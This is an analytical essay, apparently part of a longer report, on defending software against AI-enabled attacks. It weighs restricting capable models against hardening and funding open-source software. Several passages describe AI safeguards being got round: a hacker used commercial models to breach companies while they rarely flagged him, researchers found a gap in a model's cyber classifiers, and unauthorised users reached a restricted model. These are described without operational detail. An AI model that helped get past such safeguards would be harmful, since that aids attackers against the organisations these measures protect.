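If everyone depends on one supplier, a single mistake by that supplier can reach them all. The Congressional Research Service (2024) noted this risk after the CrowdStrike outage, and Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called for more vendor diversity. CrowdStrike had only 17.7 percent of the market for its kind of product, but its customers included 298 of the 500 largest American companies. Market share can therefore understate how much the most important organisations depend on the same supplier. Macs and Linux machines kept working during the outage, so an airline that used them alongside Windows could at least have kept part of its business running.

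Variety doesn't reduce the number of failures, however. Suppose every security company sends out one disastrous update a decade. In that time, a hospital that uses one company loses all its computers once, while one that splits its computers between two companies loses half of them twice. The average loss is the same. The second hospital is better off if it can treat patients with half its computers, and worse off if every ward needs both halves. Its technicians also have two products to learn and patch, and an intruder who wants only to steal records can look for a flaw in either.

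Competing products may also share the same weaknesses. Meyers told Congress that every security product he could think of uses the Windows kernel, so a competitor's bad update could crash a machine in much the same way. Competing products can also contain the same open-source component, as many did with Log4j. Variety is probably most worth paying for in the fallback. A company whose email fails may turn to chat, but Microsoft's report lists Teams among the services that the November outage affected. Customers who had bought both email and chat from Microsoft could therefore lose both at once.

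Meyers made the best argument for concentration, which he called "community immunity". When CrowdStrike stops an attack on one customer, it learns something that protects all the others, so each new customer makes the rest safer. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a company that sees attacks on thousands of networks should recognise a new one sooner. However, the danger comes from customers running the same program, and they don't need to do that to benefit from shared information. Rival companies could exchange what they learn about attackers while each writing and testing its own updates. They would lose a little time, but a mistake like the one in July 2024 would affect only the customers of the company that made it.

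## Restricting access to capable models

Protecting everyone who runs PHP or receives CrowdStrike's updates requires thousands or millions of operators to change what they do. But only a few companies make the most capable AI models, so one decision by a company or a government can change who has them overnight. Between April and October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government tried restricting who could use a model, what it would do or when the public got it.

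### Selected defenders and vetted users

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said it didn't plan to release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 more organisations, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

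Choosing partners this way makes good use of a short list, because a repair Mozilla makes to Firefox also protects people who have never heard of Mythos Preview. The method does much less for an organisation whose weak points are specific to it, such as a forgotten server or a badly configured network, because no partner will find those. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools.

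An access list also fails if outsiders get in. Just Security noted reports in April that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos. Its larger complaint was that the restriction depended on Anthropic's goodwill, since no government could have stopped the company from releasing the model to everyone. Another company with an equally capable model could decide not to restrict it.

Under vetted access, users apply for access instead of being named on a fixed list. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards that would interrupt their work. On 6 October Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

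Vetting provides information that a model usually lacks. Uren describes a hacker with questionable skills who used Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to help him break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren explains that the models couldn't know the user's intent, and Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about phishing emails. Checking the hacker's identity and employer would probably have stopped him. Such checks would do less against a patient impostor like Jia Tan, or against thieves who take over a vetted person's account, as happened to the maintainer of axios.

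### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. It released the same model to the public, with safeguards, as Claude Fable 5. Separate AI systems called classifiers monitor Fable's conversations. If they detect a request about cybersecurity or certain other subjects, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is notified. This restricts only the dangerous part of what the model can do, so everyone can use most of its capabilities.

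Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many requests that are probably harmless, because a narrower filter would miss less obvious attacks. In Anthropic's tests, which didn't include attempts to evade the safeguards, Fable made no progress on offensive hacking tasks. People can sometimes bypass such safeguards, and Anthropic thinks this is probably impossible to prevent entirely.

The drawback is that the filter interrupts many honest users. Anthropic said at the launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5 percent of sessions. Suppose 100 in every million sessions are real attempted attacks and the filter catches them all. If it intervenes in 4 percent of sessions, 39,900 of its 40,000 interventions affect people doing nothing wrong. Many of them are probably defenders, since their work most resembles an attack. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)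 reported in September that some users could expect about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions after an update. That drop would be a clear gain if the classifiers had become more accurate, but it doesn't by itself show that they had.

### The export controls of June 2026

Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

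Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a gap in Fable's safeguards. Fable had identified some software flaws and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable took very little away from attackers.

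However, Anthropic is a party to the dispute, and the government published no evidence of its own. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian reports that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accused the company of refusing to fix the gap. Krikorian, who is chief technology officer at Mozilla, a Glasswing participant, wrote that nobody outside could tell which account was true.

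Nationality is a poor guide to what someone will do with a model. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while cutting off a hospital's security team in Canada. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the order excluded cyber defenders in allied countries, and that the European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it. Krikorian says more than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), a technology industry source said that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could turn it off.

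The legal basis was also uncertain. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the government's authority plausible, but an essay in the Harvard Law Review questioned whether export rules fit a model that stays on its owner's servers and only sends out answers.

The order did lead Anthropic to train a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about misuse. The order therefore worked better at pressuring a company than at stopping attackers. Whether the government needed it to get these changes depends on whether Anthropic had really refused to make them.

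### Early access for the government

An executive order of 2 June had already set up a less strict system. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that the government uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order says that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing.

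The arrangement looked less voluntary in practice. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad launch in early July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI could hardly ignore what had just happened to Anthropic. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but didn't publish it, so outsiders can't check which models it covers or how officials decide.

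Thirty days is enough to test a model and warn the owners of the most exposed software, but not to repair much of that software. The framework also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). An AI policy specialist quoted there said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for China's leading open models.

### How long a restriction lasts

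Restricting a model loses most of its effect once anyone can download another that does the same thing. In an estimate from 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. The estimate uses the same index that showed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend. The gap is how much earlier the best closed models reached the score of GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, which was made by the Chinese company Z.ai.

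Other researchers got similar results with different tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains its July range of four to seven months. Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and nearly seven months behind on longer attacks against simulated networks. AISI trusts the second figure less because it has fewer tests of that kind. Lyptus Research estimated a gap of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI put the average gap in general ability at four months in May, so open-weight models may be further behind in cybersecurity than in other work.

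An average over many tests hides a large difference between skills. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own results, in which GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 scored about the same on a test of finding known vulnerabilities (84.5 and 83.8 percent). On ExploitBench, which tests building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. In six hours on ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted in April, completed 157 in two hours, so GLM-5.3 apparently hadn't caught up with it.

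Six to seven months may overstate the time that defenders gain. A rival company can release an equally good closed model much sooner, as OpenAI nearly did with GPT-5.5. Attackers can also use a model that is weaker than the best one but good enough for their purposes. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. Exploits of this kind were a main reason to worry about Mythos Preview, and less than seven months later a model outside any American company's control could build them.

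Price also matters. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about seventy times for the price of one attempt with Opus. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June had also already lost two months of the head start.

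The estimate could also be too short. Companies can train models to do well on public benchmarks, which would make open-weight models look closer to the best closed ones than they are in real attacks. AISI found a similar result on its own tasks, which makes this less of a worry. More importantly, AISI warns that it can't predict from its figures whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of that class within six to twelve months. Six months is a reasonable estimate for building exploits, but much too long for finding flaws, where open-weight models had caught up by August.

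### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic published its fullest results on 22 May, more than six weeks after the launch. The partners had worked on their own software, and Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows what had happened to the flaws that the model first rated high or critical. The last two rows also use ratings from maintainers and security firms.

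| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| Security firms or Anthropic had checked it | 1,752 |
| They agreed that it was real | 1,587 |
| They agreed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported it to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched it | 75 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 14 percent of the serious flaws reported to them, and barely one percent of the possible serious flaws the model had flagged. Counting flaws of every severity, Krikorian gives 1,596 reported and 97 patched, or 6 percent. Anthropic says the counts are low because many reports were recent, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and maintainers already had too much to do. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

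Organisations that owned their code moved faster. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one Firefox release, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier release with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model, and its partners, but Mozilla's fixes are in software that anyone can inspect.

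The same update also complicates the case for restriction. In three weeks, business customers used Opus 4.7, a model without special access limits, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. Anthropic attributes their speed largely to not having to work through volunteer maintainers. This suggests that having people with the time and authority to make repairs mattered more than having the best model. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, far less than it offered in credits for using Mythos Preview. If people were the bottleneck, giving maintainers a larger share might have led to more patches.

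Glasswing used the delay to make Firefox's users safer by May than they would otherwise have been. But early figures for open-source software show that many known flaws were still waiting for repair while other companies' models improved.

### Arguments against restriction, and the replies

Uren calls keeping dangerous models away from criminals "an unwinnable battle". He expects everyone eventually to have a model like Mythos 5 on their desk, and thinks governments should prepare for that. Krikorian agrees that the capability is spreading but concedes that an export control can provide "friction and time". Supporters of restriction need little more than this concession, because they can accept that criminals will eventually get these models and still want to delay it by another six months. Mozilla's own 271 repairs show what a defender can do in a few weeks. But defenders will be no safer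 when the delay ends unless they use it.

Many attackers also use whatever is easiest to get. The hacker in Uren's example relied on two commercial services, although open-weight models were available. Uren may be right that the man could now do the same work with an open-weight model on his own computer, but each extra step, such as finding a suitable model and making it work, will put some people off. Restriction does less against determined groups. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions that researchers at Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents.

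Defenders outside the chosen group have a stronger complaint. They face attackers who may soon have similar tools, and they can't search their own systems with the best ones. It partly answers the complaint that they still receive the patches others make, and that vetted access can grow faster than a list of partners. Those patches help with widely shared software but not with a water company's private code. Open-weight models are already good at finding flaws, so such a company can do much of the search without special access, but it would miss the restricted models' better judgment about which findings are real. The June order was harder to defend because it also took working tools away from vetted defenders, and restriction protects people only if somebody trustworthy still has the model.

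The Stimson Center worries more that if a few companies and one government decide who gets the best models, they can also use that power to reward friends and punish critics. The US Defense Department had begun a legal and political fight with Anthropic in February 2026, so it was reasonable to ask whether the June order was only about security. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving one political party early access before an election and denying it to the other.

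The usual reply is to put the power to restrict models under law, for example through Just Security's proposed thresholds, which would be set in advance. Krikorian asks for written reasons, a way to contest the decision and an independent check. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure and court review. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear statutory process. These critics object less to restriction than to the way the government imposed it in June. A law would still leave the best tools with a few firms, and it might favour large companies that can afford the paperwork, but it would make abuse easier to see and challenge.

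The Stimson Center warns that restriction takes money and attention from hardening, and cites the Trump administration's proposal to cut the cybersecurity agency CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027. The cut could do serious damage, but there is no evidence that interest in restricting models caused it. In Glasswing, by contrast, a restricted release directed people and money towards repairing software. The staff Anthropic transferred to improve Fable's safeguards would probably not have spent that month repairing other people's servers otherwise. Attention is harder to measure, and restriction may indeed distract politicians, who can present an export order as a solution to the whole problem.

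The June order supports the argument that restriction needs very few people to act, since a single letter made Anthropic disable two models for all its customers. This advantage applies only to companies that a government can reach or that choose to cooperate. Z.ai cooperated to some extent, at first offering GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments. But by mid-October Epoch AI was ranking it as the leading open-weight model, and nobody can vet people who run a model on their own computers.

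## Hardening software and the services that depend on it

Hardening works whoever the attacker is and whichever model they use. Neither a spy agency nor a teenager with an open-weight model can exploit a flaw that a server doesn't have. Hardening can mean writing software with fewer flaws, taking better care of components shared with other organisations, limiting how far a failure spreads, or preparing to recover quickly. There is good evidence for some of these measures but little for the rest.

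### Fewer flaws

A lot of older software is written in C or C++, where a programming mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't access. Attackers can often use such a flaw to take control of the machine. Memory-safe languages prevent most of these memory errors, either because the compiler rejects the faulty program or because the program stops before it accesses the wrong memory. Rust is a memory-safe language for the low-level work that programmers used to do in C.

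The best evidence comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. Memory flaws made up 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 percent in 2024. The share fell below 20 percent in 2025, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). Google concentrated on using safer languages for new code, so it didn't need to rewrite the whole system.

A share can also fall because other kinds of flaw become more common, so the number of memory flaws per line of code is more informative. Google had found one potential memory flaw in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its older C and C++ code. This somewhat overstates Rust's advantage, because people have had less time to find flaws in newer code. But even if the Rust code contained another 99 undiscovered flaws, its rate would be 20 per million lines,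 one-fiftieth of the rate for C and C++.

Safer code also took Google less work to maintain. Changes written in Rust spent about 25 percent less time in review than similar C++ changes, and Google had to undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Many of the same programmers worked in both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, though teams may have chosen Rust for the projects that suited it best. Google can also afford to train its staff, while a few volunteers maintaining twenty years of C code would find the change much harder.

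Rust doesn't remove every memory flaw, because programmers can relax some of its checks in specially marked sections, which make up about 4 percent of Android's Rust code. The one potential flaw was in such code, and Google fixed it before any public release. Vander Stoep says another defence in Android, which surrounds some blocks of memory with forbidden zones, would have made the flaw impossible to exploit anyway. That defence turned a silent error into a visible crash, but the crash report didn't show the cause clearly, which slowed the response until Google improved the report.

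Memory-safe languages would not have prevented the Log4j emergency, because Log4j was already written in one, Java. They also don't stop a dishonest maintainer from adding a backdoor. An audit can look for any kind of flaw, and the Cyber Safety Review Board thought a focused review could have caught the Log4j flaw in 2013. But someone still has to fix what the auditors find. The audit that the Sovereign Tech Agency paid for pointed PHP's developers toward the October flaw two years before they fixed it.

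### Better-kept components

Paying maintainers gives them time to review contributions, answer reports and prepare releases. Lasse Collin lacked that time when he was running xz alone. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) describes a fund that gave $670,000 to 67 projects in its third round, or $10,000 each, which might pay for a few weeks of a professional's time. By the end, 99 percent of the projects had turned on GitHub's main security features. This is a useful result for so little money, but it measures precautions, not break-ins avoided. Comparing funded projects with similar unfunded ones over several years would give better evidence.

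A software bill of materials lists every component in a product, with its version. When a flaw in a component becomes public, the product's owner can search the list instead of examining every machine. The organisations that coped best with the Log4j flaw already knew where they used Log4j, which suggests that such lists help, although the Cyber Safety Review Board didn't measure how many hours the lists saved.

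Such a list is useful only if it is complete and current. Most of the affected Java packages depended on Log4j indirectly, so a list of direct dependencies would have missed it. Someone also has to act on the information. Programmers were still downloading flawed versions of Log4j in 2025, years after those versions had been publicly identified.

### Limiting how far a failure spreads

Isolation puts barriers between systems so that an attacker who takes over one can't immediately reach the rest. For example, a hospital might keep its scanners on a separate network from its email. The browser sandbox, which GPT-6 Astra's browser exploit couldn't get past by itself, works the same way. But isolation is inconvenient. If doctors need scans on the computers they use for email, somebody has to open a path between the two networks, and each path weakens the barrier.

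Removing dependencies also limits how far problems spread. The systemd developers' decision to stop loading xz's library would apparently have defeated the backdoor before anyone knew it existed. But a team that drops a package often has to write the same function itself, and its version may contain flaws that nobody else will look for. Removing code that a program doesn't need is almost always worthwhile, but shortening the list of dependencies is often not a good enough reason to replace well-tested code.

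Perrow made the general case for limiting harm in *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), a book about natural disasters, industrial accidents and terrorism. He thought prevention would keep failing, mostly for ordinary reasons such as cost-cutting, weak regulation and bad management. This brought him closer to the critics who blame organisations for accidents, but his remedy was still structural because he doubted organisations would improve enough. He wanted to shrink the targets by reducing concentrations of dangerous materials, of people living in risky places, and of economic and political power in the companies that control important infrastructure.

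A tank holding less chlorine poisons fewer people when it leaks, whether the cause is an earthquake, rust or a bomb. Perrow applied similar reasoning to software. He objected to Microsoft's dominance because one company's flaws exposed so much of the economy, and he preferred networks of smaller organisations that could fail separately. His objection extended to political power, because a company that everyone depends on can more easily resist rules that would make it safer.

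The usual objection is that concentration exists because it saves money. Ten small data centres need more buildings, managers and guards than one large one, and customers pay for them every year, whereas a disaster may never happen. Large companies can also be better at security. DreamHost patched its whole network against the PHP flaws within about a day, while many organisations that ran their own machines missed a few. Splitting DreamHost into a hundred small hosts might have left more websites exposed.

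This weakens Perrow's argument more for software than for chlorine, because splitting up a company can leave each part with less expertise, while chlorine is no more poisonous in smaller tanks. His advice makes most sense where customers can keep a large provider's expertise and still limit the damage from a failure, for instance if the provider runs its services in separate regions that can recover independently.

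### Recovering quickly

A backup helps only if the attacker can't reach it and staff have practised restoring from it. Until systems are restored, people can keep working by hand, but more slowly and only if they still know how to do the job without a computer. In March 2019, ransomware spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer. The company refused to pay, ran many of its plants by hand and restored its data from backups. It kept making aluminium but still lost tens of millions of dollars. This was a single well-run recovery, so we can't use it to estimate what a typical company would save.

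No country can keep every service running by hand, so Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026), in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, propose that a government first decide what must not fail. The authors include senior Estonian officials, bankers, and executives from a company that builds government software. They say Estonia, which suffered a national cyberattack in 2007, has since faced campaigns by a much larger adversary. A small country can't match that adversary's spending, so the authors aim to make incidents "non-decisive" instead of preventing all of them. An attack that closes a tax website for a day may then embarrass the government without stopping ambulances or wage payments.

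Choosing which services are essential is hard because ministries and companies will all want their own on the list. But it forces planners to ask what each essential service depends on. For example, an ambulance service with backup radios may still be unable to work if its staff can't unlock the building.

### Why a component that everyone uses is short of money

Suppose an audit of a free software component costs $200,000, and fixing the flaws it finds would save 10,000 companies an average of $500 each. The audit would save $5 million in total, but a company that paid for it alone would spend $200,000 to save $500, while its competitors got the repaired component for nothing. Each company does better by waiting for another to pay, and often nobody does. Many companies also don't know that they use the component. And some of the harm from a break-in falls on outsiders, such as customers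 whose passwords are stolen, so companies may spend too little on securing even the software they know they use.

*The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) gives two main estimates, which Whitacre (2024) explains in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*. Rewriting the most widely used open-source packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company that uses a package had to write its own copy, the total would be $8.8 trillion, more than two thousand times as much. The second figure depends heavily on assumptions, and the Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

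Whitacre rejects the $8.8 trillion estimate because companies wouldn't write thousands of copies of the same program. If free software disappeared, other firms would write replacements and sell them. In an appendix, the study's estimate for this case is only $177 million. Whitacre's objection is more credible because he wants open-source developers to have more money, and the larger number helps his cause. But $177 million is much less than the $4.15 billion it would cost to write the packages once, so it seems too low an estimate of what buyers would pay.

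How much to spend on security depends on how much harm the next dollar would prevent, which these figures don't measure. A more useful finding, from heise online's *Harvard study*, is that about 5 percent of developers account for 96 percent of the value to users. Paying them properly would cost very little compared with the $3.4 trillion a year that, by the study's estimate, companies already spend on software.

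### Who pays

In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, Quintin (2026) argues that corporations should contribute both money and people, using the PHP emergency as the main example. Some already give money. OpenSSF (2026) lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that gave $12.5 million in March for OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, a programme that pays for security work in open-source projects. Amazon's security director says in the Linux Foundation's announcement that Alpha-Omega has already helped with critical repairs to Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, and to Python's package registry.

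OpenAI contributes mainly labour and access to models. In Patch the Planet, it has security engineers check its models' findings before sending them to maintainers, so that maintainers don't have to sort through false alarms. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) says the firm cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers for the programme.

*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at least five other coalitions appeared between May and July 2026. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced Lightwell, Chainguard announced Athena, and the Linux Foundation announced Akrites. A group of financial companies and another led by the chipmaker Nvidia followed. In July, the US government started Gold Eagle to receive vulnerability reports and coordinate fixes. The European Commission's June technology package includes about €2 billion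 for open source, according to Clubic's *Les Big Tech contrôlent plus de 70% du cloud européen* (2026).

| Programme | Main funder | Contribution | Results or stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, March 2026 | AI and cloud companies | $12.5 million | Tools and expert help for maintainers |
| Secure Open Source Fund, third round | GitHub and sponsors | $670,000 | 67 projects completed security work |
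| Patch the Planet | OpenAI | Engineers' time and access to models | In the first week, 64 proposed code changes and 51 public reports across 19 projects |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Up to $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations | By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them |
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | $5 billion | Repairs for Red Hat's business customers |
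| EU technology package | European Union | About €2 billion | Less dependence on foreign suppliers |

The sums aren't directly comparable. Model credits are worth less to a maintainer than cash, the European money is for open source in general, and Lightwell's $5 billion is also an investment in Red Hat's own business. Still, the $5 billion is 400 times what the AI and cloud companies gave in March, as economics would predict, because a company will spend far more on repairs it can sell to its customers than on repairs that help everyone equally. The work may still benefit others if Red Hat passes its patches back to the original projects.

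Paying people to find flaws can also leave maintainers worse off if nobody pays for repairs. Poireault reports that monthly messages to the security team of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from about nine to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called his project's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because people with similar AI tools kept sending duplicate reports. Several coalitions scanning the same popular projects without coordinating would make this worse.

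Some people close to the work doubt that October will change much. Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?* (2026) quotes a PHP Foundation board member, Nils Adermann, who worries that "people will just not care enough". The number of new programmes this year is some reason for hope, but most began before the emergency. Maintainers also need another month of scanning less than they need people who will still be there in five years.

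### What the law requires

Laws can reduce free-riding by making companies responsible for the components in the products they sell. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is the most ambitious attempt, covering most hardware and software sold in the EU. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says the act came into force on 10 December 2024, but its full product rules don't apply until December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to design products securely and deal with vulnerabilities for as long as they support them. The act also requires a list of each product's software components, but the list only has to cover top-level dependencies. It would have left out Log4j for many of the programs affected by the Log4j vulnerability in 2021.

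Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. A full notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same and the final report is due within a month. The reports go to a national response team and usually also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* indicates that organisations that support open-source projects without selling them will also have to report, but their duties haven't started.

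Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that the reporting duty covers products already on the market, including those the manufacturer no longer supports. But the manufacturer doesn't have to search its old products for problems, and its duty to fix flaws ends when support does. A hospital with a ten-year-old device may therefore learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in it and still have no right to a patch.

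It is too early to know whether the act makes anyone safer. Early warnings should help, because a response team can tell other owners of the same product. They also spread sensitive information to more people, which is how the PHP secret got out. A leak matters less when attackers are already using the flaw, though it could give one group's secret exploit to other attackers. Partly for this reason, the act lets response teams delay sharing a report in exceptional cases.

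### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan extend the argument for hardening to all AI risks. They favour many defences, of which making the models themselves safe is only one. Kapoor and Narayanan make the argument more fully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They argue that resilience doesn't depend on predicting which company or country will produce the next dangerous model. A control on models has a single point of failure, since one discovery that made models much cheaper to train could defeat it, whereas defences spread across thousands of organisations are unlikely to fail all at once.

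Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the early internet, when worms caused billions of dollars in damage and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. Companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, testing their software automatically, and improving their browsers, operating systems and patching. Nobody responded by restricting access to computers. Some free testing tools have found flaws at a superhuman scale for years, and they ended up helping defenders, who can run them on their own code with full access. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that this transition was painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk in the next one. They want experts to use AI to search these systems for weaknesses, and they want people who report flaws in them to be rewarded.

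The precedent applies better to finding flaws than to exploiting them. The older tools mostly found ways to crash a program, and a skilled person then had to build the exploit. The models of 2026 made their clearest advance in that second step. Defenders also took years to catch up with the worms, and many people lost money in the meantime.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislatures to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of organisations to change their habits. They don't think the US government is good at this. By contrast, a government can restrict a company with a single order. Restriction also feels fairer to many people because the company that created the risk bears the burden, whereas hospitals and taxpayers usually pay for hardening. A government could answer this objection about fairness by charging AI companies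 for part of the hardening.

Kapoor and colleagues expect the slow pace of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. Yet the Knight First Amendment Institute essay accepts that attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. If both claims are right, criminals will use new models quickly while hospitals take years to prepare for them. Neglected organisations may therefore suffer the most harm before money for resilience reaches them, though this doesn't make resilience a mistake.

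### Equipment, staff and time

No patch is available for much old equipment, including more than half of the PHP hosts that Censys surveyed in October. Owners can replace or isolate such machines, but a factory controller may cost far more to replace than a web server, and a public website can't be isolated because it has to stay reachable. Zorz reports that OpenAI asked whether governments or operators should use a vulnerability to get into machines that they own or are allowed to manage, but can no longer log in to, and patch them from inside. OpenAI also imagines constant scanning of the whole internet that would either alert owners or repair their systems.

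Staffing may be an even bigger obstacle. A security chief at Chainguard told Poireault that banks had used advanced models to find vulnerabilities "they are not equipped to fix". If banks can't keep up, a small-town water company with no security staff can't either. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems. Hiring a specialist for each at $100,000 a year would cost $5 billion annually, and there may not be enough specialists to hire. Sharing one specialist among every fifty systems is much more realistic. It would cost $100 million a year, but each utility would get about a week of the specialist's time annually.

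The Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, started a project in August to prepare practical guidance for essential services facing AI-powered attacks. According to *IST Launches the Fragile Foundations Sprint*, the project is also meant to lay the groundwork for later action. Clear advice could save a small utility a great deal of time, but its staff would still have to carry it out.

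Hardening is also slow. Google, one of the richest companies in the world, took about six years to cut memory flaws from three-quarters of Android's vulnerabilities to under a fifth. The main product rules of the Cyber Resilience Act apply only three years after the Act came into force. If open-weight models really trail the best closed ones by six or seven months in cybersecurity, attackers will get several new generations of tools while such changes are under way. Quick measures such as installing patches, testing backups and disconnecting unneeded machines should therefore get funding first, although safer languages may do more in the long run.

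Finally, defences can add the complexity that Perrow warned about. CrowdStrike's sensor crashed the machines it was meant to protect. A system that could patch any server on the internet would carry a similar risk on a larger scale, because one bad repair or one stolen key could affect them all. Gold Eagle's collection of unrepaired vulnerabilities will be an obvious target for spies. These risks don't rule out either idea, since abandoned servers and duplicate reports do harm every day. But they favour measures that remove something, in line with Leveson and colleagues' advice to eliminate hazards before adding protection. Vander Stoep says that years of adding protections around unsafe code in Android slowed down both the phones and the programmers and still didn't give enough assurance.

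## AI dangers that hardened software does not remove

Once someone has written a patch, millions of machines can install it within a day, and their owners can usually remove it if it causes trouble. Much of the case for hardening software depends on this. Some dangers of advanced AI can't be repaired this way, either because they harm people's bodies or because the fault is in the model.

### Biological weapons

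A vaccine is the closest thing to a software patch for the human body. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and in December Britain authorised the first vaccine backed by results from a large trial. That was very fast for a vaccine, but health services then had to inject people one at a time. PHP's developers took ten weeks to write their patch, and one large hosting company installed it across its whole network in about a day.

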